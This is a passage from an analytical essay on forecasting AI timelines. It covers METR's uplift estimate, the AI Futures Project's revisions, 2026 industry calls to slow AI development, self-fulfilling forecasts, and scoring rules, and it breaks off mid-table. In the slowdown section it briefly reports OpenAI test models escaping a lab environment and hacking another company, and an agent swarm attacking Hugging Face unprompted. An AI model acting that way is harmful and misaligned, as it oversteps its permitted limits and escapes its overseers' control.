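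The earliest and latest dates are more than a year apart, partly because the filtered model lets automation speed up further automation, while the uplift method only extends a trend. The filtered model also usually has AI already matching a median researcher's taste in September 2026, so less progress remains to be made. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the filtered model's date moved later, because few of its runs had grown that way. The methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on information from Anthropic and none tests whether METR attributed the right share of the speed-up to AI.

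Filtering a simulation means running thousands of possible histories with different inputs and discarding those that don't match the new observation. If 4% of 10,000 runs match, the new forecast comes from 400 combinations of inputs that the authors had thought unlikely. This is the correct way to learn from evidence if the model's structure is sound, but a large surprise is also a reason to doubt the structure.

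Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the model, and thought a reading this high had a 4% chance if the model was right and a 50% chance if the model was wrong or the measurement was off. The two explanations then have weights of 0.9 × 4% = 3.6% and 0.1 × 50% = 5%, so confidence in the model should fall from 90% to 3.6 / 8.6, or about 42%. A filter can't show this, because it only compares runs of the same model.

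The authors considered whether different inputs or changes to the model's structure could explain what had gone wrong, but reached no strong conclusions. Some possible causes were already apparent in August, when co-author Brendan Halstead noted that the model's input data had not been updated since December, that spending on AI now looked likely to be higher, and that a rumoured backlog of pretraining gains might push progress above the trend in 2026. The backlog would matter most for the new forecast, because developers can use it up.

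### The case against 2027

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely accepted METR's findings at first but changed position within weeks. One objection is that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. A model by Ryan Greenblatt suggests that if Anthropic's compute for experiments had grown twice as fast as its trend, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

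The other objection is that staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work imply choices nobody would make. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the newest models rather than return to GPT-5.2. Those answers imply that the newest models make each person about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast, but this is the gain over GPT-5.2, not over having no AI.

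Together, the two effects give a speed-up of about 1.4 (1.24 × 1.1). That is within the range METR considered plausible but well below its central estimate of 1.9, so the objections explain less than half of the measured acceleration unless one of the effects is larger. Tadepalli does expect the true uplift to be somewhat higher. The objections do more damage to the forecast dates, because a speed-up of 1.1 from AI would be fully consistent with the August model's forecast.

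Tadepalli also doubts that SAR would quickly lead to TED-AI. Expertise in medicine or management comes from experience, which AI companies may be slow to collect even after automating AI research. METR's report has no evidence on this, so it gives people who already expected a long delay between the two milestones no reason to change their minds. The group's forecast for SAR could be right even if its forecast for TED-AI is years too early.

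In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. He agrees with the direction of the revision but thinks it came months late.

### The scenario's pace against events

AI 2027 makes enough dated predictions for others to check its pace. The predictions for August 2025 were the easiest, and *Checking in on AI-2027* found that all of them had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late.

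In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that events overall were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts objected that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the AI 2027 group's own estimate, AI was giving only 17% of the uplift predicted for that point. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction, though the group replied that revenue later exceeded the prediction.

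By August the group estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, a development that takes 20 months in the scenario would take about 27. The group thought the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The scenario's account of mid-2026 was less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and AI companies were less secure than the scenario described. The largest error concerned public attention to AI, which had not grown on the survey measure the group had chosen.

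The November figure is the first to put actual progress ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. If METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of schedule. Less than a year earlier, uplift had been the measure furthest behind. The two measures are not identical, but they are similar enough that the reversal needs an explanation. AI may have become useful to researchers very quickly in 2026, as Anthropic's staff reported. The early estimates may also have been too low, or the late one too high.

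AI is far behind the scenario on tasks it completes alone. Naam calculates that the scenario's curve now overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can finish by more than a hundredfold. The authors expected part of this gap. Lifland treated a threshold of ten years on METR's tasks as equivalent to six months of real work, which allowed for a factor of 20. Naam's comparison of METR-style horizons with company data gives factors of 33 and 41, only about one doubling more. The rest of the gap arose because the scenario's curve also ran ahead of METR's measurements.

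### Good updating or a model that says little?

If a forecast date moves by years every few months, the forecasters might be learning quickly, or their model might be able to produce almost any answer. A reader of the group's grading post raised a similar issue, asking how much each new data point could change the estimates.

Nobody should be able to predict which way good forecasters will revise their forecasts. If they know they will give an earlier date next month, they should give it now. The group's record doesn't clearly fail this test. The group moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. If each direction were equally likely, three revisions in a row would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

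Large or frequent revisions can also be a sign that a forecaster is overreacting to new information. If a forecaster is well calibrated and starts with a probability of p, the squares of all later changes add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the answer is known. For a starting probability of 30%, that is 0.21. Someone who moves between 30% and 55% four times has already reached 0.25 and is probably reacting to noise. This calculation doesn't work for the AI Futures Project, because the group has made too few revisions and has changed its headline milestone from a superhuman coder to AC and then to SAR.

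The group's reasons for its revisions are more informative. It changed its model in December and its measurements in April. In August it mostly added methods, and its dates moved less, which is roughly what one would hope to see. The November revision is harder to defend. Six weeks before METR's report, as Zvi points out, Anthropic had estimated an overall speed-up of at least 1.5, and a group that took the company's figures seriously could have moved its dates part of the way then. The group waited for outside confirmation, which is understandable when the company has an interest in the answer, but as a result Lifland's median jumped by about three years within three months.

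The August model was specific enough for evidence to contradict it. It assigned a probability of less than 4% to something that METR's estimate implies has happened, whereas almost any time horizon would have been compatible with the wide distributions of 2025. This specificity made the model more useful, but the low probability counts against its calibration. Lifland's August distribution for AC ran from June 2027 at the 10th percentile to October 2070 at the 90th, which made it much harder to contradict but also much less useful to anyone planning for the next two years.

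## The 2026 calls for a slowdown and forecasts that change their own outcome

The AI Futures Project's November forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would break that condition. People at the leading AI companies had been asking for a slower pace since July, partly because of what they expected AI to do next.

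### From a staff letter to proposed limits

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The week before, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company, as Gold reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

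On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, though without halting training. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the access of an employee, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down.

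Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they supported the proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, sees the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors who can't afford to comply.

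On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None limits the pace of development. Companies also kept releasing models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which came out ten days after Amodei's essay.

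Two more proposals followed on 30 November, a few hours apart. Amodei asked Congress to make frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he also wants regulators to be able to block the training of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He backed three bills in Congress (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), which Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* discusses among ways to restrain China. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days and had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

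Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

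### Which forecasts were given as reasons

| Who and when | What they expected | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff, July | Companies could be close to automating AI research, with effects that are hard to predict | Tools for pacing development |
| Amodei, September | Within 6–12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet | A slower pace, in three steps |
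| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Automated researchers in 2027 | A pause, then an international agreement |
| Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, 22 November | A burst of advances in pretraining, conceivably as soon as 2027 | Common limits on capability |
| Amodei, 30 November | AI may be able to build its successor in the near future | A legal speed limit |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | AI could pass beyond human understanding and control | Limits agreed among companies |

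Pachocki relies most directly on a forecast. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he recalls that once a model predicted text well enough, it began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research, and that alignment and monitoring work would probably not keep up. Altman gives no date in his 30 November announcement. He says only that society will "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

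Amodei's September forecast was a personal worry about the coming year, not a forecasting group's timeline. He based it on much faster progress since about the summer and on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so.

Outside forecasts such as *AI 2027* may have influenced these people, but their stated reasons don't establish it. METR's assessment of Anthropic and the AI Futures Project's revision appeared in November, too late to have prompted the first slowdowns. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic disclosed a training delay in a share prospectus filed on 26 October. Rapid progress could also have separately shortened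 the forecasts and alarmed the executives. Stephanie Chan, who signed the July statement, cited the failure of her own predictions as a reason for concern, because AI kept surprising her however often she updated them.

### Publishing a number that stays true

The sociologist Robert Merton described how a prediction can make itself come true in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his example, a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. Merton called the reverse a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. In January 2026, Amodei described the belief that doom is inevitable as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", a line quoted in Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He presumably wanted his September warning about a swarm to help prevent the outcome it described.

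A public forecast can still be right if the forecaster allows for how people will react to it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Suppose producers decide how much to supply based on the price they expect. If a forecaster announces a high price, producers supply more and the price falls. A forecaster who knows how producers react can look for a price that will still be correct after they have responded to the forecast.

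The same works for probabilities. Imagine that publishing a probability p of some AI disaster prompts enough action to leave a true chance of 0.7 − 0.5p. Publishing 0.7 leaves a chance of 0.35, so the forecast was too high. Publishing 0.2 leaves 0.6, so it was too low. The forecast is self-consistent only when:

p = 0.7 − 0.5p, and therefore p = 0.7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.47

Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point. Grunberg and Modigliani's argument shows that one exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast and both stay within fixed limits. The true chance can't be below p when p is 0 or above p when p is 1, so an unbroken curve of the true chance against p must meet the line where the two are equal.

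If governments respond abruptly once a forecast passes some threshold, it can be impossible to publish a correct forecast. Suppose they act only if the published probability of an event is at least 0.5, and their action cuts its chance from 0.6 to 0.3. Any forecast below 0.5 leaves the true chance at 0.6, and any forecast of 0.5 or more lowers it to 0.3, so no published number is correct. A correct forecast can exist if the threshold is uncertain. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a forecast of 0.48 has a 40% chance of prompting action. The overall chance of the event is then 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48, which matches the forecast.

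Forecasters rarely know in advance how people will respond to their forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when forecasters keep correcting their forecasts to fit the latest results. In the first example, a forecaster who starts at 0.7 would then publish 0.35, 0.53, 0.44 and 0.48, approaching 0.47 because each error is half the size of the last. If the true chance moved by more than the forecast did, the errors would grow instead. This method suits frequent events such as loan defaults much better than the arrival of AGI.

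Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish forecasts that match the results they produce from forecasts that get the best score. Suppose belief in a technology attracts money, so that publishing a forecast of p makes the technology's chance of success 0.1 + 0.8p. A forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecast of 1 raises the chance to 0.9 and improves the expected score to 0.1 (lower is better). A forecast of 0 scores equally well because it discourages funding and lowers the chance to 0.1. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would therefore do best by exaggerating in either direction.

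### How a limit would change the trend

When policy changes, a forecaster may also need a different model. The economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that people's decisions depend partly on the policies they expect, so relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. The effect of a tax credit on investment, for example, depends on whether firms expect the credit to last. AI companies that expected a limit on capability next year might likewise hurry to finish training runs before it took effect. Progress would then speed up before slowing down, and a forecaster who extended either trend would be wrong.

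OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, has a similar weakness. It tracks how well a model predicts text, and Pachocki acknowledges that it misses advances made after pretraining. Such advances account for most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. A limit on perplexity would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and perplexity would become a less reliable indicator of ability just as regulators started to depend on it.

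Amodei's waiting period would change the shape of the growth curve. Suppose each generation of models builds the next. The first takes 120 days, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The table adds a 90-day wait after every generation, on the assumption that nothing useful happens during the wait.

| Generations | No waiting period | 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 days | 210 days |
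| 5 | 403 days | 853 days |
| 10 | 536 days | 1,436 days |
| Infinitely many | 600 days | Never complete |

The waits remove the finite-time singularity because infinitely many of them can't fit into a finite period. The real delay would be shorter, since people and older models could continue research. The rule might not apply to some forms of progress, because they would never produce a model that counts as much more capable.

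Anthropic's own 14-day wait would cause a much shorter delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a scenario in which AI reaches a critical level of ability after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days could add 12 to 18 months. Häggström compares the company's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

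### Money and rivals

A forecast that AGI is near can also bring it nearer. In a reversed version of the threshold example, a published probability of at least 0.5 attracts investment and raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.6. Either 0.3 or 0.6 would then be a correct forecast if investors believed it, so research into the technology alone could not determine which is right.

Investors pay for expected progress. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. When Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic was seeking a $2 trillion valuation in a share listing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Infobae. But these sums don't show that an earlier forecast date attracts more money than a later one, because investors also care about current revenue and each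 company's market position.

The stock market's reaction to the training delay is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the news appeared. Tech Trenches interprets this as a sign that investors didn't think the six-week delay would hurt the company, but also notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

The evidence for racing is better. The July statement describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Amodei said in October that the company had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. A company that expects the next few months to be decisive has more reason to avoid such a loss.

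The same forecast can therefore push people in opposite directions. In January, Amodei thought AI might be one or two years from building its own successor and expected the commercial race to heat up, as quoted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. He came to favour slowing down, while Trump saw the potential gains as a reason to go faster. Nobody has measured which reaction is stronger, so it is uncertain whether such forecasts speed up or slow down AI development overall.

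### Chips, electricity, revenue and politics

AI changes the conditions for its own development even when nobody publishes a forecast. Better models earn more, and the revenue pays for more computation. Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on computation, and revenue grows with the square root of the computation it uses. If the company doubles that share, computation doubles at first. Revenue then rises by 41%, which pays for 41% more computation. Each later step is smaller, and computation ends up at four times its starting level. If revenue rose in direct proportion to computation, the growth would continue until something else stopped it.

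Limited supply may stop it. If spending on chips doubles while factories can produce only 30% more, prices rise by about 54%. Memory works the same way, except that AI companies also have to outbid the makers of phones and computers. Electricity adds another delay, because a data centre can't run its chips until it has power. Over several years the effect can reverse, since high prices encourage people to build new factories and power stations. A shortage that slows AI in 2027 could therefore lead to more computing power for AI in 2031.

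Forecasters can model revenue and supply fairly well. Companies and their suppliers publish accounts, and the size of factories and power stations under construction is known years before they open. Other quantities are uncertain, such as how much revenue rises with better models or how quickly supply responds to prices, but forecasters can correct their estimates as new data arrives. They should still model revenue and supply together, because separate trends for spending and chip prices could imply purchases of more chips than anyone will make.

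Politics is much harder to put into an equation. Within a few weeks in 2026, a swarm of agents attacked a company, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and the heads of rival companies agreed they should go slower. In late September, the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation of several AI companies, which AI Central links to a series of incidents with agents. Forecasters have only one such sequence to learn from, and a different president might have answered Amodei differently. *AI 2027* made its largest error on public attention, despite detailed thought about it.

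A forecaster can still include politics by describing a few possible responses and giving each a probability. More capable AI probably makes strong public opposition more likely, because it can do more damage and threaten more jobs. That would make a slowdown most likely in the futures where AI would otherwise have advanced fastest. A forecaster who added the same delay to every future would give too much probability to very early dates.

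### Conditions that can't be checked

In the example with a government threshold, no single probability was correct, but two conditional forecasts are: 0.6 if the government does nothing and 0.3 if it acts. Publishing them doesn't make either one false, and the government can see from them what its action would achieve, which a single number wouldn't show. An overall probability still requires the chance that the government will act, which publication can change, but this reflexive part of the forecast is now separate from the technical part.

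However, "if there is no slowdown" can mean two things. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path or a slow one. If nobody slowed it down, automated researchers would arrive by a certain date in 80% of the fast cases and 20% of the slow ones, or 50% overall. But fast progress alarms people, so governments impose a slowdown in 60% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones.

| | Share of all cases with no slowdown | Arrival in those cases |
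|---|---|---|
| Fast path | 20% | 80% |
| Slow path | 45% | 20% |
| Together | 65% | 38% |

If the question is how soon AI could arrive with companies going as fast as possible, the right answer is 50%. But if forecasts are scored only when no slowdown happens, AI will arrive in 38% of those cases, and a forecaster who honestly said 50% will look overconfident. Since August, the AI Futures Project has defined its dates by what is technically feasible, which is closer to the first kind of forecast, though only the second kind can be scored directly.

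The condition also has to be clear enough for people to judge whether it was met. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", given how close the leading companies are to one another. Häggström would hardly call the company's measures a slowdown. If automated researchers have not arrived by the end of 2027, people could disagree about whether any slowdown was "substantial", and so about whether the AI Futures Project's forecast failed or never applied. Anthropic had disclosed its delay before the forecast was made, so that delay is a weak reason to say the forecast never applied, but Amodei has said he may extend it.

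Outsiders might not know whether a delay had happened. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the run begin. A legal waiting period with independent inspectors would be much easier to score than a company's private decision to take more time.

Vague conditions can make poor forecasters look good. Suppose forecasters give 100 events a 70% chance each, and only 50 happen. If they can dismiss half of the 50 failures by pointing to some delay, 50 of the remaining 75 forecasts were right. That is 67%, close enough to 70% to look well calibrated. To prevent this, they would have to define "substantial" before the outcome was known, and apply the definition to their successes as well as their failures.

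Even when a forecast states its condition clearly, only one of the two futures can be observed. If governments impose a long slowdown and automated researchers don't arrive in 2027, nobody will be able to see whether they would have arrived without the slowdown, so a warning that worked would look the same as a false alarm.

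## How to state uncertainty about takeoff

A clear condition makes a forecast easier to judge, but some critics doubt that the number attached to it means much. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast #54*, a newsletter essay, accuses *AI 2027* of "mathiness", the use of mathematics to make speculation look credible. The graphs, equations and technical appendices make it hard for readers to tell measured inputs from guesses.

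The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster needs either similar past cases or a reliable theory to justify a probability to a sceptic. Asteroid forecasters have both, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and they can calculate the damage from physics. Nobody has either for human extinction caused by AI, so the probabilities are guesses, and they vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on a graph.

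A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster estimates small probabilities accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet we would need roughly a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get a better Brier score.

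They criticize government policy that relies on extinction probabilities, but they think forecasts of AI milestones are worthwhile because success with earlier milestones is evidence of skill with later ones. A takeoff forecast contains both kinds of claim. The date when AI can finish month-long tasks is a milestone. But forecasters have no past cases for how fast progress will be after AI has taken over research, and the theory depends on quantities such as *r* and σ that researchers have barely measured.

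Eli Lifland answers critics of *AI 2027* by arguing that nobody can forecast AGI from measured quantities alone, so forecasters should at least publish their guesses for others to criticize. The critic titotal could find the model's faults because its code was available and only about 300 lines long. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, describes an even simpler check, rerunning the code with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero, which would be impossible if the forecast were only a hunch. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that probabilities let people track who is usually right.

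A forecast without numbers is still a guess. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. One reader might take that as 5% and another as 40%. Christiano has also put the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government at one in three within a year if nobody slows down, according to a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). That forecast is much easier to dispute because it has a number, a deadline and a condition.

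The critics' best reply is that a decision rarely needs a precise probability, and that governments owe people a better justification than a guess when they impose burdens on them. But leaving AI alone is also a decision. A commenter pointed out that if the forecasts are too unreliable to support restrictions, they are also too unreliable to support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. The newsletter essay has a similar weakness. It said, without giving a probability or date, that AI had shown no evidence of the creativity that scientific discovery requires, and AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

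Forecasters should therefore publish numbers, but, as the critics argue, they should also tell readers which inputs are guesses and how much the forecast changes when those guesses change.

### Combining models that disagree

A forecaster who takes two models seriously can treat each weight as the probability that the model is roughly right. Suppose model A, in which AI speeds up its own development, gives automated researchers a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Model B, in which a shortage of computing power holds progress back, gives 25%. The forecaster puts 40% weight on each and reserves 20% for everything both leave out, such as a war, a financial crash or a new approach to AI. If the chance of arrival in that remaining case is 10%, the combined probability is:

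0.4 × 70% + 0.4 × 25% + 0.2 × 10% = 28% + 10% + 2% = 40%

The same calculation for other dates gives a whole distribution. All the inputs are invented.

| Arrival by the end of | Model A | Model B | Neither model right | A and B equally, no reserve | With 20% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 5% | 5% | 17.5% | 15% |
| 2028 | 70% | 25% | 10% | 47.5% | 40% |
| 2032 | 90% | 50% | 25% | 70% | 61% |
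| 2040 | 98% | 80% | 45% | 89% | 80% |
| 2060 | 100% | 95% | 65% | 97.5% | 91% |

If we interpolate linearly between these points, the reserve moves the median from mid-2029 to late 2030. It also roughly doubles the width of the 80% interval, moving its end from 2043 to about 2059, while the start was 2027 before the reserve was added. Nearly all the widening is at the late end because this forecaster expects most omissions to cause delay. Someone more worried about an overlooked breakthrough would put more of the reserve on early dates.

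Without the reserve, the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 would be 47.5%, and a 40% reserve would lower it to 32.5%. No calculation can settle the right size because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a model can't be used to estimate the probability that it is itself wrong. But past surprises offer some guidance. If outcomes that a forecaster's models gave less than a 5% chance keep happening, the reserve has been too small.

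Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* debate whether to average the models' probabilities or take the geometric mean of their odds, which means multiplying the odds together and taking a root. The choice makes little difference in the example above, where the geometric method gives 37% instead of 40%. But if one model gives 50% and an equally weighted one gives 1 in 10,000, the simple average is 25% and the geometric method gives 1%. A single extreme probability can dominate the geometric result. The simple average fits better when each model's weight is the chance that it is right, because a 50% chance that the first model is right implies at least a 25% chance of the event.

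Several models in the AI Futures Project's November update share evidence, and neither method corrects for this. A forecaster who gave each of those models equal weight would count the same few observations repeatedly.

### What a surprise costs

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between a very low probability and an extremely low one, but the logarithmic score does. In its simplest form, the penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and ln is the natural logarithm. A perfect forecast scores zero.

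| Probability given to what happened | Logarithmic penalty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| 4% | 3.22 | 0.92 |
| 0.4% | 5.52 | 0.99 |
| 0% | Infinite | 1 |

Giving 4% instead of 40% to an event that then happens lowers a forecaster's logarithmic score by 2.3 points, and each further tenfold reduction lowers it by another 2.3. Someone who had been undecided between this forecaster and a rival who said 40% should now favour the rival by ten to one. To catch up, the forecaster would need about eight other events in which they gave 80% to the outcome and the rival gave 60%.

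If METR is right about the speed-up at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues lose at least 3.2 points under natural-log scoring for the August model's figure of under 4%. This score is provisional because METR's range is wide. Forecasters still shouldn't avoid low probabilities. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 4% scores 0.47 points better than one of 40%, so 4% has the better expected score whenever the true chance is below about 17%.

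Metaculus uses the log score because its infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens discourages forecasters from calling anything impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the score also pushes unsure forecasters towards the high end of their range. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% does best by reporting about 5%. But that is also the correct probability for a single event given those beliefs, so the incentive distorts forecasts less than it seems to.

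A forecaster who misses a date should lose some credibility, but not all of it. In November Zvi Mowshowitz warned that if 2027 passed quietly, people would try to discredit everyone who had taken an explosion that year seriously. In *AI #194*, he compares this with the position of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were 99% sure of Hillary Clinton. If Clinton had won, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility. Suppose one person gives automated researchers a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and another gives 5%. The evidence would favour the second person by 1.9 to one if they don't arrive, and the first by ten to one if they do.

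### Dates and speeds together

A forecast that gives any probability to "never" has no mean arrival date, because "never" can't be averaged with dates. Replacing "never" with a distant year makes the mean depend on the year chosen. In the combined forecast above, 9% of the probability lies after 2060 or never. Counting that 9% as the year 3000 instead of 2100 makes the mean 81 years later but leaves the median unchanged. The median exists as long as eventual arrival is at least 50% likely, but the mean makes sense only with a condition such as "if AI arrives by 2100".

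Separate forecasts for the date and speed of takeoff can also mislead, because the two share some causes. In this invented example, a fast takeoff means AI takes a year or less to go from automating AI research to matching top experts at virtually everything.

| Automated researchers arrive | Fast takeoff | Slower takeoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 26% | 14% | 40% |
| 2029–2040 | 12% | 28% | 40% |
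| After 2040, or never | – | – | 20% |

Fast takeoff accounts for 38 of the 80 percentage points before the end of 2040, or just under half. An early, fast takeoff leaves the least time to prepare. The table gives it a 26% chance, but a planner who had only the separate figures and assumed that date and speed were unrelated would calculate 19%.

The relation between the date of takeoff and its speed can also run the other way. In Davidson's model, a wider gap between useful AI and full automation makes takeoff earlier but slower. A forecaster therefore has to say which uncertainty matters more. Simulations make this easy because every run produces both a date and a speed, and publishing the pairs would take no extra work.

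A scenario also combines a date with a speed, but it describes only one path, while a forecast spreads probability over all possible paths. The newsletter essay cites a calculation by the AI critic Gary Marcus, who gave each of eight conditions in *AI 2027* a 5% chance and multiplied them to get about 4 in 100 billion. This calculation assumes the conditions are independent. If the first has a 5% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is about 1%. Neither number is the chance of superintelligence in 2027, because it could also arrive in many other ways.

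A scenario is better used to test whether a plan would work in that situation. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is.

### How forecasters report uncertainty now

Many forecasters give a median. In *AI Timelines*, an older dialogue, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and the researcher Ege Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. The medians make the disagreement obvious, but readers need the full curves, which the dialogue also includes, to see how much probability each person put on the next few years. Readers also can't interpret a median given in years instead of as a date unless they know when the forecaster gave it.

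Giving several percentiles is more informative than giving only a median. Lifland's August median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, but his 90th percentile was forty years later.

The AI Futures Project's November figure of 35–65% for AI that matches top experts before 2028 looks like the range of its six authors' answers, but a reader could easily take it for something else, such as an uncertain shared estimate of 50%. Listing the six numbers separately would have added one line and shown whether most of the group was near the top or the bottom of the range.

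A forecaster can convey a lot with two numbers, as Erdil's current forecast shows. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and has a median of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo puts the chance of that explosion above 50%.

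If an explosion would quickly bring full automation, Erdil's figures imply a chance of about 10% a year until the end of 2028 and about 4% a year afterwards. That is a reasonable view for someone who thinks AI research will either take off soon or run into a long bottleneck. But in the conversation itself, Erdil said 10–20% over three years, and if the chance before 2029 is 10%, the yearly chance would stay at about 5% throughout. Patel's summary also doesn't define "full automation", which could come years after the explosion if it includes physical work. A few more words about the definition and the deadline would have made Erdil's view much clearer.

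### Plans that don't need one probability

Erdil and Kokotajlo's probabilities differ by a factor of more than two, but Patel reports that they agree on the need for a serious plan in either case. Methods for deep uncertainty are designed for such situations, in which people can't agree on a model or its probabilities. People use them to find choices that would work reasonably well whichever view is right.

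A forecaster who sees no good reason to prefer 40% to 45% can report an imprecise probability, which is a range that includes both. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier mixture example keeps the 20% reserve but accepts any weight on model A from 20% to 60%, with the rest on model B. The chance of automated researchers by the end of 2028 then runs from 31% to 49%. This range shows how well the forecaster can justify the 40% figure. It differs from the 80% interval for the arrival date, which could be wide even if everyone agreed on every probability.

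The next step is to look for a plan that does well across the range. The losses in this table are invented, and lower is better.

| Plan | Loss if AI arrives early | Loss if AI arrives late |
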